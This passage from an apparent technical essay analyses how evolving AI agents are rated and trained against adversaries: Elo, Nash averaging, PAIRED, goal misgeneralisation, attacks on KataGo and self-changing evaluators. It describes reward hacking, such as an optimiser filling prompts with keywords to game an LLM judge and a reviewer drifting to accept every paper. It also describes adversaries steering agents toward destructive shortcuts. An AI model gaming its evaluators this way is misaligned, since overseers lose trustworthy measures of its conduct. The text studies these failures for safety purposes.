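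| Games of training for the controller | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

With half the training, the controller that used Habitats policies overtook the policy trained from scratch. But the advantage came from few tasks, as both averaged 10 on five of the ten at that point. Several tasks closely resemble rewards that Habitats had evolved (both The Sorting Table and the Ascending Sort task require cards in rising order), which is a good sign for the method but makes the test less demanding. The three robot environments had no such test.

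### A survival rule with no test for harm

Neither of the two survival conditions tests for harm, and the only other filter checks that the reward program runs. Any reward can therefore stay in the population, whatever behavior it encourages, if a policy can learn it and no other policy does better on it.

One of the evolved Cart-Pole rewards shows that this rule does not distinguish desirable behavior from failure. The standard task is to balance the pole upright, and a hanging pole is a failure. The Downward Stroller rewards the agent for letting the pole hang straight down while the cart moves along the track. Bolouri and colleagues present it as a discovery, which is fair in a toy environment. But the search has no record of which states a person would regard as failures, so it would treat a reward for emptying a database the same way. The rule may even work against caution, because a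 reckless policy replaces a careful one if it scores higher on the same reward.

In their responsible-use statement, they acknowledge that, outside simulations, automatically written objectives could lead to unintended goals or exploit flaws in the evaluation. They call for restricted permissions, independent evaluation and human approval before deployment. These safeguards don't change which agents the search selects.

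### Elo ratings

The most common way of reducing a table of contests to one number per agent is the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players *i* and *j* have ratings *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with larger changes for more surprising results. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so they would stay the same if every rating rose by 500 points.

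Elo ratings, like any single scale, can't represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between rock and paper, though paper always wins. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found a milder case among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo, V, beat another, P, in 70% of games. P beat an older program called Zen every time, and Zen beat V in 60% of games. The Elo ratings wrongly predicted that P would usually beat V and that V would usually beat Zen. An extended version of Elo, which gives each player two more numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results, predicted all three winners correctly.

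Copies of an agent can also distort the ratings, and this weakness is more serious for evolving populations because evolutionary search normally produces near-copies. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have a rating of 0. Adding an exact copy of C raises B to 63 and lowers A to −63, because B now has two easy opponents and A has two hard ones. B is then rated 126 points above A, even though A still beats it 90% of the time.

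Copies among the tests have a similar effect. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated a leaderboard on which developers keep submitting whichever new model gets the highest Elo rating. The starting prompts happened to call on some skills more than others, and over time the models improved mainly in those skills. This narrowing was worse when the simulation also added prompts, favouring those that best separated the existing models. It did not occur when the ratings came from a game-theoretic equilibrium, the idea behind Nash averaging.

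### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies make no difference. It treats an evaluation as a game between two players. One chooses agents and gains from high scores, while the other chooses tests and gains from low scores. Each may spread its choice over several options with different probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can improve its result by changing its own probabilities alone. An agent's rating is its average score over the tests, weighted by the test player's equilibrium probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one with the most evenly spread probabilities. (In the formal version each player chooses both agents and tests, which makes the game symmetric but leads to the same ratings.)

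In this invented example, there are two agents and two tests, and a higher score is better on both.

| Agent | Capability test | Safety test | Plain average | Nash rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Let *q* be the probability that the test player picks the capability test. Agent A's expected score is then 0.6*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.4*q*, and agent B's is 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), or 0.5 + 0.4*q*. The agent player will pick the agent with the higher expected score, so the test player does best to make the two scores equal, with *q* = 0.625. Both agents then get a rating of 0.75, even though A passes all of the safety test and B fails half of it.

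Duplicating the capability test would lift B's plain average to 0.77 and lower A's to 0.73, reversing their order. The Nash ratings are designed not to change when a test is duplicated, and they stay at 0.75 because the two copies split the original test's probability of 0.625.

But the ratings still depend on which other agents are present. If we add an agent C that scores 0.8 on both tests, it gets 0.8 whatever *q* the test player chooses, and neither A nor B does better than that when *q* is between 0.5 and 0.75. The most even choice in that range is 0.5, which gives A a rating of 0.80 and B a rating of 0.70. Adding C breaks the tie between A and B, although neither of them has changed.

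A safety test can also drop out of the ratings. If every agent scores higher on safety than on capability, the test player never picks the safety test. An agent that scores 0.70 on capability and 0.80 on safety then rates above one that scores 0.60 and 0.99, although it fails safety cases twenty times as often.

Rescaling makes this worse. In their main experiment, on 54 Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 to 1, since the games award points on very different scales. The same rescaling would turn A's scores into 0 and 1 and B's into 1 and 0, so each would be rated 0.5. Both ratings would still be 0.5 if B had scored 0.99 on safety.

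In the Atari experiment, human players tied with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had seemed better than humans overall because the collection has too many games that suit programs. They also note limits of the method, which depends on the quality of the data, can't detect differences between tests unless those differences affect the available agents, and doesn't let the user choose the weights.

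*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that the protection against copies covers only exact copies, with no guarantee once a copy differs even slightly, as copies in an evolving population usually do. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended the protection to games with more than two players and games that are not strictly competitive, but their method still rates agents relative to one another.

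### Who decides which tests matter?

Duplicating a test doesn't change the ratings in Nash averaging, so a user can't give an important test twice the weight by entering it twice. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. In the example above, a developer who cared more about safety might enter the safety test twice. The plain averages would move to 0.87 for A and 0.63 for B, but the Nash ratings would stay at 0.75. The developer could still leave the safety test out of the game and apply it as a separate requirement, which is probably better.

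Lanctot and colleagues also found that very few tests determine the ratings. With eight agents and 54 Atari games, Nash averaging put all its weight on four games. When they added a human and a random player, it again used four games, only one of which was the same. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task, it used two tasks. Most of the weight went to online shopping, the one task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 tied in the ratings with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

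Lanctot and colleagues instead use social choice theory, the study of voting. They treat each test as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores don't need rescaling, because only the order within each test counts. Users can weight a test by giving it more votes. Some voting rules also resist distortion by cloned agents, so a developer can have that protection and still control the weights. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries. If one agent beats each of the others on a majority of tests, the rule picks that agent, and if the agents beat one another in a cycle, it spreads probability over them. GPT-4 came first on AgentBench under all nine voting rules they tried.

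Voting discards the size of a difference in scores, however. With two votes for safety and one for capability, A would beat B in the example above, as a safety-minded developer would want. But A would get the same vote on the safety test whether B scored 0.5 or 0.99.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared rating algorithms by how quickly they find the correct ranking. In each round, an algorithm receives noisy scores for two agents on one test and updates its ranking. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect. The error counts both missing members of the true top three and mistakes in their order. The simulated data had eight agents and 50 tests whose rankings mostly agreed, and the Atari data had eight agents and 57 games.

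| Method | Error on simulated data | Error on Atari data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization, a voting method, adjusts ratings to minimise disagreement with the individual votes. Elo did reasonably well on both datasets despite its known flaws. The plain average was the best method on one dataset and the worst on the other. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates its probabilities after every round.

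These results are more useful for reducing the number of evaluations than for judging safety. The comparison measures each method against a ranking assumed to be correct. For the simulated data, the researchers started from a known ranking. For Atari, they used the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 separate game rankings, weighting every game equally. Nash averaging does not aim at such a compromise, so it was bound to do badly. And since the correct answer is always a single order, Elo can't score worse for imposing one on agents that beat each other in a cycle.

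Noise is another reason to be cautious with any of these methods. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studies α-Rank, which handles cycles and games with many players. α-Rank simulates a random walk from agent to agent that favours moves to agents with better results, and ranks each agent by the share of time the walk spends on it. The paper proves a bound on how many matches are enough for a correct ranking. The bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap between results, so halving the gap quadruples the bound. Habitats plays ten attempts for each entry in its matrix, so when two policies are about equally good, luck will sometimes determine which survives.

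### Safety comparisons and safety thresholds

If the table includes a test that measures harm, a developer can use a ranking on that test to see which of several candidates does the least harm. The ranking can also show whether a new version is worse than its predecessor, provided both faced the same cases. A developer with limited time for careful testing can use a ranking to decide which agents to examine first. The full matrix can show more specific results, such as which attacker does best against a given defender, or which agents have abilities well outside their own objective.

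A decision to release an agent usually also depends on how much harm it causes. If three agents cause harm in 1%, 2% and 3% of attempts and another three in 10%, 20% and 30%, both trios have the same order and rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1, but only the first meets a limit of 5%. A method that uses only the order or the rescaled scores has to rate the two trios identically, so no cut-off on its ratings can tell them apart. Nash averaging on raw scores keeps the original units, but its weights depend on the population, as the arrival of agent C showed. Its rating of 0.75 therefore can't be reliably compared with a fixed limit, because the same cut-off would be strict in one generation and lenient in the next.

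Adding a reference agent with a known harm rate helps somewhat. If the reference causes harm in 4% of a test's cases, an agent that does less harm on the same test has a rate below 4%. But the 4% has to be measured on a fixed scale, and a developer who has such a scale can apply it to the other agents directly.

A developer could add a column to the cross-evaluation matrix for a harm test that the search can't alter, leave its scores unscaled, and keep it out of the survival rule so that it remains an external test. For a population of 30 policies, the column would add 30 entries to a table of 900. The test would cover only the harms that its designers thought of.

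## Does training against an adversary that designs the environments make an agent safe?

People can't write harm tests for situations they haven't imagined. One response is to train the agent against a program that searches for situations in which the agent does badly. This makes agents more robust, but only to failures that lower the reward, and only in situations the search can reach.

The best-studied version is unsupervised environment design. A developer specifies what can vary in an environment, such as the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings for training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of choosing them. Domain randomisation picks the settings at random and rarely produces anything like a proper maze. A minimax adversary picks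 the settings that give the agent the lowest score, so the adversary learns to wall off the goal. PAIRED, the paper's own method, favours mazes that a second agent can solve but the agent being trained fails to.

### How PAIRED works

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once. The designer builds each maze by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles. The protagonist is the agent that the developer actually wants to train. The antagonist attempts the same mazes, but its reward matches the designer's. In a maze with settings *θ*, the regret is

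$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P),$$

where *U* is the total reward (later rewards count for slightly less), *π<sup>A</sup>* is the antagonist's policy and *π<sup>P</sup>* is the protagonist's. The antagonist's score stands in for the best score achievable in the maze, which nobody knows.

In each round, the designer builds a maze and both agents attempt it several times. The program takes the antagonist's best result, subtracts the protagonist's average, and uses the difference as the regret. Reinforcement learning trains the designer and the antagonist to raise the regret and the protagonist to lower it. If the antagonist's best result is 0.8 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the designer earns 0.5. In an unsolvable maze both agents earn nothing, so the designer earns nothing either. Faster solutions earn more, so the regret tends to be highest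 in the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, and the difficulty rises gradually.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed and no agent had trained on. PAIRED's agents solved the two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents from minimax training solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either. The researchers also trained a version of the one-legged Hopper robot against an adversary that could push on its joints. Once they lifted the limit on the adversary's strength, a minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

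A small example in the paper's appendix shows why regret gives different results from worst-case scores. In it, an agent must choose between two policies without knowing which environment it will face.

| Policy | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Policy A has the better worst score but never achieves anything, while policy B has the lower worst-case regret. Favouring policy B is an advantage of regret, since people seldom want an agent that does nothing. But policy B would still have the lower worst-case regret if it lost 99 points in environment 2 instead of 1. Minimising regret is not a particularly cautious rule, because it weighs a loss in one environment against a missed gain in another.

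### What the guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues proved that, under several conditions, the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret over the environments the designer can build. They also proved that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too, provided the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the variation within either.

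The theorem applies only if the networks reach a Nash equilibrium. It does not show that training gets them there, and Dennis and colleagues note that training several agents together may not converge. PAIRED turned out to be unstable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) used several fixes, including bonuses that keep the networks' choices varied, to bring its performance up to that of simpler methods that store and replay difficult environments.

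The guarantee also requires the designer and the antagonist to be the best possible pair against the protagonist. In practice, the antagonist is another network that has usually trained for as long as the protagonist. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, its measured regret is zero, as if it were impossible, and the designer gets no reward for building it. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which doesn't rule out a weakness that both share.

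The guarantee covers only the settings the developer left open. Regret also compares the agent with the best achievable performance, so an agent with no regret can still be unsafe. Suppose the best possible driver would crash in 30% of attempts on some icy road. An agent that also crashes in 30% of attempts has no regret there, so the adversary stops choosing that road. A developer who accepts crashes in at most 5% of attempts would have to keep the agent off that road, and would learn this only by measuring crashes directly.

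The remaining condition is that the reward is right, and for safety this matters most.

### When the reward leaves out the harm

Suppose an agent has to move a company's files to a new server and is rewarded for finishing quickly. The safe policy makes a backup first and scores 0.9. A shortcut skips the backup and scores 1.0, but it occasionally destroys files, which the reward does not count.

The safe policy therefore has a regret of 0.1, while the shortcut has a regret of zero. Once the antagonist has found the shortcut, the designer gets a reward of 0.1 in environments where the shortcut works and zero in the others, so it learns to build more environments where the shortcut works. If the protagonist takes the shortcut in a fraction *p* of attempts, its regret is 0.1(1 − *p*), which reaches zero only when it takes the shortcut every time. Training could satisfy every condition on the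 networks and still produce the harmful policy.

The adversary can make matters worse than random training would. If the shortcut works in one environment in a hundred, an agent that trains on random environments gains only 0.001 per attempt on average from learning it, and may never learn it. An adversary that builds only environments where the shortcut works raises the average gain to 0.1.

The same mechanism helps if the reward penalizes the harm. The table compares an evaluator that deducts 0.3 whenever the agent skips the backup with one that makes the same deduction but detects only 30% of cases.

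| Deduction for skipping the backup | Safe policy's score | Shortcut's average score | Policy with zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | Shortcut |
| 0.3 in every case | 0.90 | 0.70 | Safe policy |
| 0.3 in 30% of cases | 0.90 | 0.91 | Shortcut |

If the deduction is applied reliably, the designer earns 0.2 for each environment in which the protagonist still takes the shortcut, so it keeps building such environments until the protagonist stops. With a deduction of this size, the evaluator has to catch more than a third of the shortcuts for the safe policy to score higher. Regret leaves out whatever the reward leaves out, so an adversary trained on regret will search thoroughly for the wrong environments.

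This also applies to language models. SPADE's designer gets a higher reward when its hint helps the solver, and the reward in the tool-use environments doesn't account for damage. A hint that leads to a quick but destructive solution would therefore increase the designer's reward.

### Estimates that don't measure regret

Even with a perfect reward, exact regret can be computed only in the simplest tasks, because it requires knowing the best possible policy. Most current methods use no antagonist and rely on one of two scores that are easier to compute. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in an environment and subtracts the agent's own prediction of its reward there. Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the agent's predictions and ignores shortfalls.

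In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these scores pick out the right environments, using JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal using laser range readings. They took an agent from training, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%, and computed both scores for each. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss was a little better, but so noisy that solved levels often scored highly too. As a result, the agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions are poor because it sees only part of its surroundings.

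The results supported the theory. Agents trained only on solvable levels, with the failure rate as the regret, were among the best. The same score worked badly when the program could also pick unsolvable levels, which is the more realistic case.

Their replacement is learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest at *p* = 0.5 and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. Training on high-learnability levels, mixed with random ones, beat the established methods in all four of their test domains. This is a sensible way to build skill, but it leaves a safety gap. If an agent does the wrong thing every time in some situation where a better choice exists, regret there is at its maximum but learnability is zero, so the agent would train on that situation only when it came up among the random levels.

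Luck can also inflate these scores. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in a blog post by the investment firm Amplify Partners, points out that a teacher rewarded for a 50% success rate could flip a coin and ask which side came up. Learnability would be at its maximum even though true regret would be zero, since no policy can beat a fair coin. PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting an average result from a best one, so a few lucky guesses by the antagonist would push its estimate to about 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to environments that have no randomness and end in either success or failure.

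Their way of testing agents may be more useful for safety than their way of training them. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran the agent ten times on each, and picked the levels where it did worst. They then reran it on those levels and reported the new success rate, because the agent may have done badly on some of them by chance. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, the methods had similar average success rates but differed clearly on their worst levels. A developer could use the same procedure to find the levels where an agent does the most harm, if a program can detect that harm.

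### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The case that training on regret improves safety is strongest when the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal the developer did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to find the cheese or to go to the corner, and both earn almost the same reward in training. If the cheese is somewhere else after deployment, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will still navigate the maze well, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese.

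They first showed why ordinary training allows this. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the two goals require different behaviour in a share *α* of the training mazes, and that training stops within *ε* of the best possible average. Going to the corner loses at most *α* on average, so if *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can end with a corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, such a mouse loses at most 0.01 on average. But its regret in those mazes is large however rare they are, and an adversary can train it on them repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within *ε* of the minimax-regret optimum also scores within *ε* of the best possible average on any mixture of the same mazes, including the one it meets after deployment.

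The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds: the corner world, one where the mouse might learn to seek a dish instead of the cheese on it, and one where it might learn to hoard keys instead of opening chests. Telling mazes, where the intended and unintended goals diverge, made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mazes. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 telling mazes.

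With random training, the agents learned the wrong goal unless the share of mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one was at least about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the corner world, every regret-based method produced the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The best method combined ACCEL, which stores high-regret mazes and trains on slightly edited copies, with a maze-solving program that computed exact regret. It learned the right goal in all three worlds at every share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. At that share, a random test of 10,000 mazes would have only about a 10% chance of including a distinguishing maze, so an adversary can find cases that ordinary testing would probably miss.

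However, this success depends largely on calculating regret exactly. When ACCEL had to estimate the best achievable reward from the highest reward seen so far, it did worse than random training in the world with keys and chests. Training there usually offers 3 keys and 10 chests, while the telling levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely scores well on the telling levels by chance, so the estimate was too low and the adversary passed over them. Less flexible methods also failed when the share of telling levels was too small. No solver can compute the best possible outcome for an agent that handles a company's email and databases, so the results with estimated regret are more relevant to such agents.

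Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward reliably reflects the true goal in the rare mazes, though they acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in rare cases like these. If the reward had been given for reaching the corner, a corner-seeking mouse would have had zero regret everywhere, and the adversary would have found nothing. They are optimistic about the future because they expect more capable systems to make more capable adversaries too.

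### What happened in Go

Go is a good test of that optimism, because the programs are far stronger than people and the reward fully captures the aim of winning. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. In a sense its opponent designs its environment, since the opponent's moves determine the positions it faces.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings because it made serious blunders against them, although amateurs beat them easily (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). They also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to beat such programs the same way without a computer's help.

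If KataGo had played an equilibrium strategy, no opponent could have expected to win more than half its games, averaged over both colours. It lost 97%, so years of self-play had left it far from the equilibrium that the theorems describe, even though Go has fixed rules and a perfect reward.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They checked each defended program against the old attack, then trained new attackers against it. They also varied how far KataGo could look ahead before each move, since examining 64 positions is enough for superhuman play.

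KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker, but a new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when the network examined 4,096 positions per move. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, this fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. Another attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games at 512 positions. After the developer added positions from both attacks to the training, a further attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 positions.

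The second defence was a small-scale form of co-evolution. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved defender. The last defender beat all earlier attackers and the last attacker beat all earlier defenders, so a tournament over past opponents would have shown historical progress on both sides. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders won 81% of games against the last defender at 512 positions, using less than 5% as much training computation as the defender.

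For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models. The resulting program played at a professional level but lost to the same kind of attack. Having ruled out the type of network as the cause, they regard self-play itself as a likely one, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way will rarely punish a mistake that both make. PAIRED has the same problem with shared weaknesses.

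The defences stopped the known attacks almost completely, and the attackers' win rates dropped as KataGo looked further ahead. These results would have justified claiming that the defended program withstood a particular attack, but each time it remained vulnerable to others, which only a newly trained attacker could show.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in Seoul. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap, although some analysts had thought a human would need six. In the deciding game, he concentrated on territory and avoided fights, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. The match suggests that the gap between the best human and the program is narrower than people had assumed, but it does not test the defences, because Shin won by playing good Go with a head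 start.

### Environments written by language models

Language models that train against an attacker model also become harder to attack from outside. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the success rate of one automated attack fell from 45% to 7%. Other systems use learned adversaries to create whole scenarios. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker to design waves of enemy units against a team of four defenders. After 500 episodes, the defenders had learned to spread out and concentrate their fire, and they survived for an average of 83 steps, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. Defenders that trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps, but the two teams' robustness can't be compared from these figures because they faced different attackers.

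*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) is closer to PAIRED and makes stronger claims. It uses GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the agents' policies as Python programs, for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated city driving. In each round, GPT-5.2 writes several variants of the current policy for the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the best. It then tests every policy in every environment, with 100 episodes for each pair. From the success rates it computes a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of policies, each used with a set probability, chosen to make the average success rate in the mixture's worst environment as high as possible. Finally, GPT-5.2 writes variants of the latest environment, and COvolve adds the one in which this mixture does worst.

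Sygkounas and colleagues present the equilibrium as a guarantee of robustness, and it does protect against forgetting. When they kept only the latest policy, its performance on earlier environments declined. But the guarantee covers only the environments already in the table. This invented example has two policies and two environments.

| Policy | Success in the old environment | Success in the new environment | Probability at equilibrium |
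|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

The mixture succeeds in about 63% of episodes in either environment, and no other probabilities give a higher success rate in the worse of the two. But the program will pick the next environment because the mixture does badly there, and success in it could be 10%. The 63% is also an average over the policies in the mixture. COvolve picks one policy at the start of each episode, so in 38% of episodes in the newer of the two environments, the agent uses a policy that fails four times out of five. Someone who meets the agent once may care more about this risk than about the average.

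Like the adversaries that Dennis and colleagues criticised, COvolve's adversary lowers the agent's success rate and does not use regret. Sygkounas and colleagues name regret as a possible improvement. Helper functions that people wrote for each domain stop the adversary from writing impossible environments, but they also limit the range of environments the search can reach.

Each run produces its own environments, so Sygkounas and colleagues did not average the main results over runs. They reported one representative run, with a second in the appendix. They also tested the agents on standard environments. On three mazes, the mixture and the latest policy alone both succeeded every time, but these mazes were much simpler than the evolved ones, so they could not show which was better. In a city that the driving agents had not seen, the mixture succeeded in 71% of episodes, the latest policy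 in 62%, and a mixture with equal probabilities in 13%. These averages come from only two runs, so the difference between 71% and 62% is at best weak evidence that the mixture is better than the latest policy.

Unlike in the file-moving example, the success rate in the driving task counts some harms. An episode fails if the car hits something, runs a red light or takes too long. Training therefore pushes the adversary toward traffic in which the agent crashes. But the success rate counts a late arrival and a collision as the same failure, so an agent that fails in 29% of episodes might be crashing in nearly all of those failed episodes or in very few.

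## What happens to scores when the evaluator changes during the search?

COvolve evolved the traffic but kept the rule for counting a failure fixed. Several systems published in 2026 let that rule evolve too. This makes scores harder to interpret, because an agent's score can change even when it does the same thing in the same environment.

Developers accept this partly because some tasks have no benchmark. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but no program can reliably tell whether a research paper is sound. Fixed evaluators also become less useful over time. In one run reported in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the reviewer of research papers never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judging model gave extra credit for certain keywords, and an optimiser exploited this by changing the agent's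 prompt so that every explanation opened with a preamble full of them. Even without such exploitation, a judge becomes less useful as the agent improves because, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the agent's answers become closer in quality and judging models are bad at fine distinctions.

A fixed judge doesn't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge with confidence calibrated in advance, and the judge's average reward never exceeded the agent's true accuracy during training. The researchers could check this only because the questions had an answer key.

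Human judgment is the oldest substitute for an answer key. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to judge the results and discard unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*).

### Epochs, anchors and erasure

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (paper published in June 2026 and revised in October) replaces most of that human judgement with an anchor, a fixed set of labelled cases to which it repeatedly compares a changing evaluator. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that edits its own code, it keeps an archive of agents and makes new ones by modifying old ones. It changes the prompts, tools and code around the language model but not the model's weights. In the paper-writing experiments, each archive entry contains a writer, a reviewer, and a "meta-agent" that can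 edit all of the code, including its own.

The search is divided into epochs, and one reviewer stays frozen throughout each epoch. The program repeatedly chooses between creating a new entry and evaluating an existing one once. To evaluate a writer, it has the writer draft a paper from a title and abstract, and the frozen reviewer accepts or rejects the draft. To evaluate a reviewer, it gives the reviewer a human-written paper whose acceptance or rejection is already known. For each evaluation, the program records a pass or fail and which frozen evaluator, if any, the result depended on.

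Epochs end at checkpoints, which occur when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. At each checkpoint, the program compares the frozen reviewer with challengers from the archive, using only their results on the anchor, which here consists of 100 papers, half accepted and half rejected. A candidate that has judged *S* papers correctly and *F* incorrectly is scored at the 5% quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*). This score is deliberately cautious, since the candidate's true accuracy is probably higher. A reviewer that is right on 8 papers out of 10 scores 0.53, and one that is right on 75 out of 100 scores 0.67, so the second wins despite its lower observed accuracy. If there is a tie, the frozen reviewer keeps its place.

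If a challenger wins, the program makes it the fixed reviewer for the next epoch and erases every record that depended on the old reviewer. For example, if the old reviewer accepted 90% of a writer's papers, the writer loses that record and gets a new one only when the search returns to it. The program keeps results on the anchor and from executable tests because they never depended on the reviewer.

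Erasing old verdicts keeps the search from adding up verdicts that reviewers reached by different standards. When the developers turned erasure off, the search kept returning to the same agents, and replacements stopped as old verdicts piled up.

### How much can a replacement lose?

The developers prove a limit on how much worse a new evaluator can be than the old one. Let *Q*(*e*) be evaluator *e*'s true score on the whole anchor and *b*(*e*) the estimate at the checkpoint, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than *η*. The winner *w* has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the old evaluator *o*. It follows that

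$$Q(w) \ge b(w) - \eta \ge b(o) - \eta \ge Q(o) - 2\eta.$$

Suppose *η* is 0.03. The old reviewer has a true score of 0.80 but an estimated score of 0.77, and a challenger has a true score of 0.75 but an estimated score of 0.78. The challenger replaces the old reviewer because its estimate is higher, and the true score falls by 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.06. If the program could measure every candidate exactly, *η* would be zero and no replacement could lower the anchor score.

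The limit applies to each replacement separately, so losses can add up. With *η* at 0.03, losses over five replacements could in principle total 0.30. *η* is also not always small, because the cautious score is far from the observed accuracy when there is little evidence. For the reviewer that was right on 8 of 10 papers, the cautious score is 0.27 below the observed accuracy.

More importantly, *Q* measures only accuracy on the anchor. We can't tell from the limit how the new evaluator will judge papers unlike those in the anchor, including those the search's own writers produce, or whether the writers are getting better.

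The bound becomes looser when the search also uses an adversarial pool, a collection of AI-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted. The new objective gives half its weight to accuracy on accepted human papers, a quarter to accuracy on rejected human papers and a quarter to the share of the pool that the reviewer rejects. The pool changes each time the reviewer is replaced, so the bound has to allow for a further loss of up to *δ*, the largest change in any evaluator's score from swapping pools. Because the pool has a quarter of the weight, *δ* can be as large as 0.25. The anchor terms, which measure accuracy on human papers, never change, but a reviewer can make up for a 20-point loss of accuracy on accepted human papers by rejecting 40 percentage points more of the pool.

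### Which scores stay comparable?

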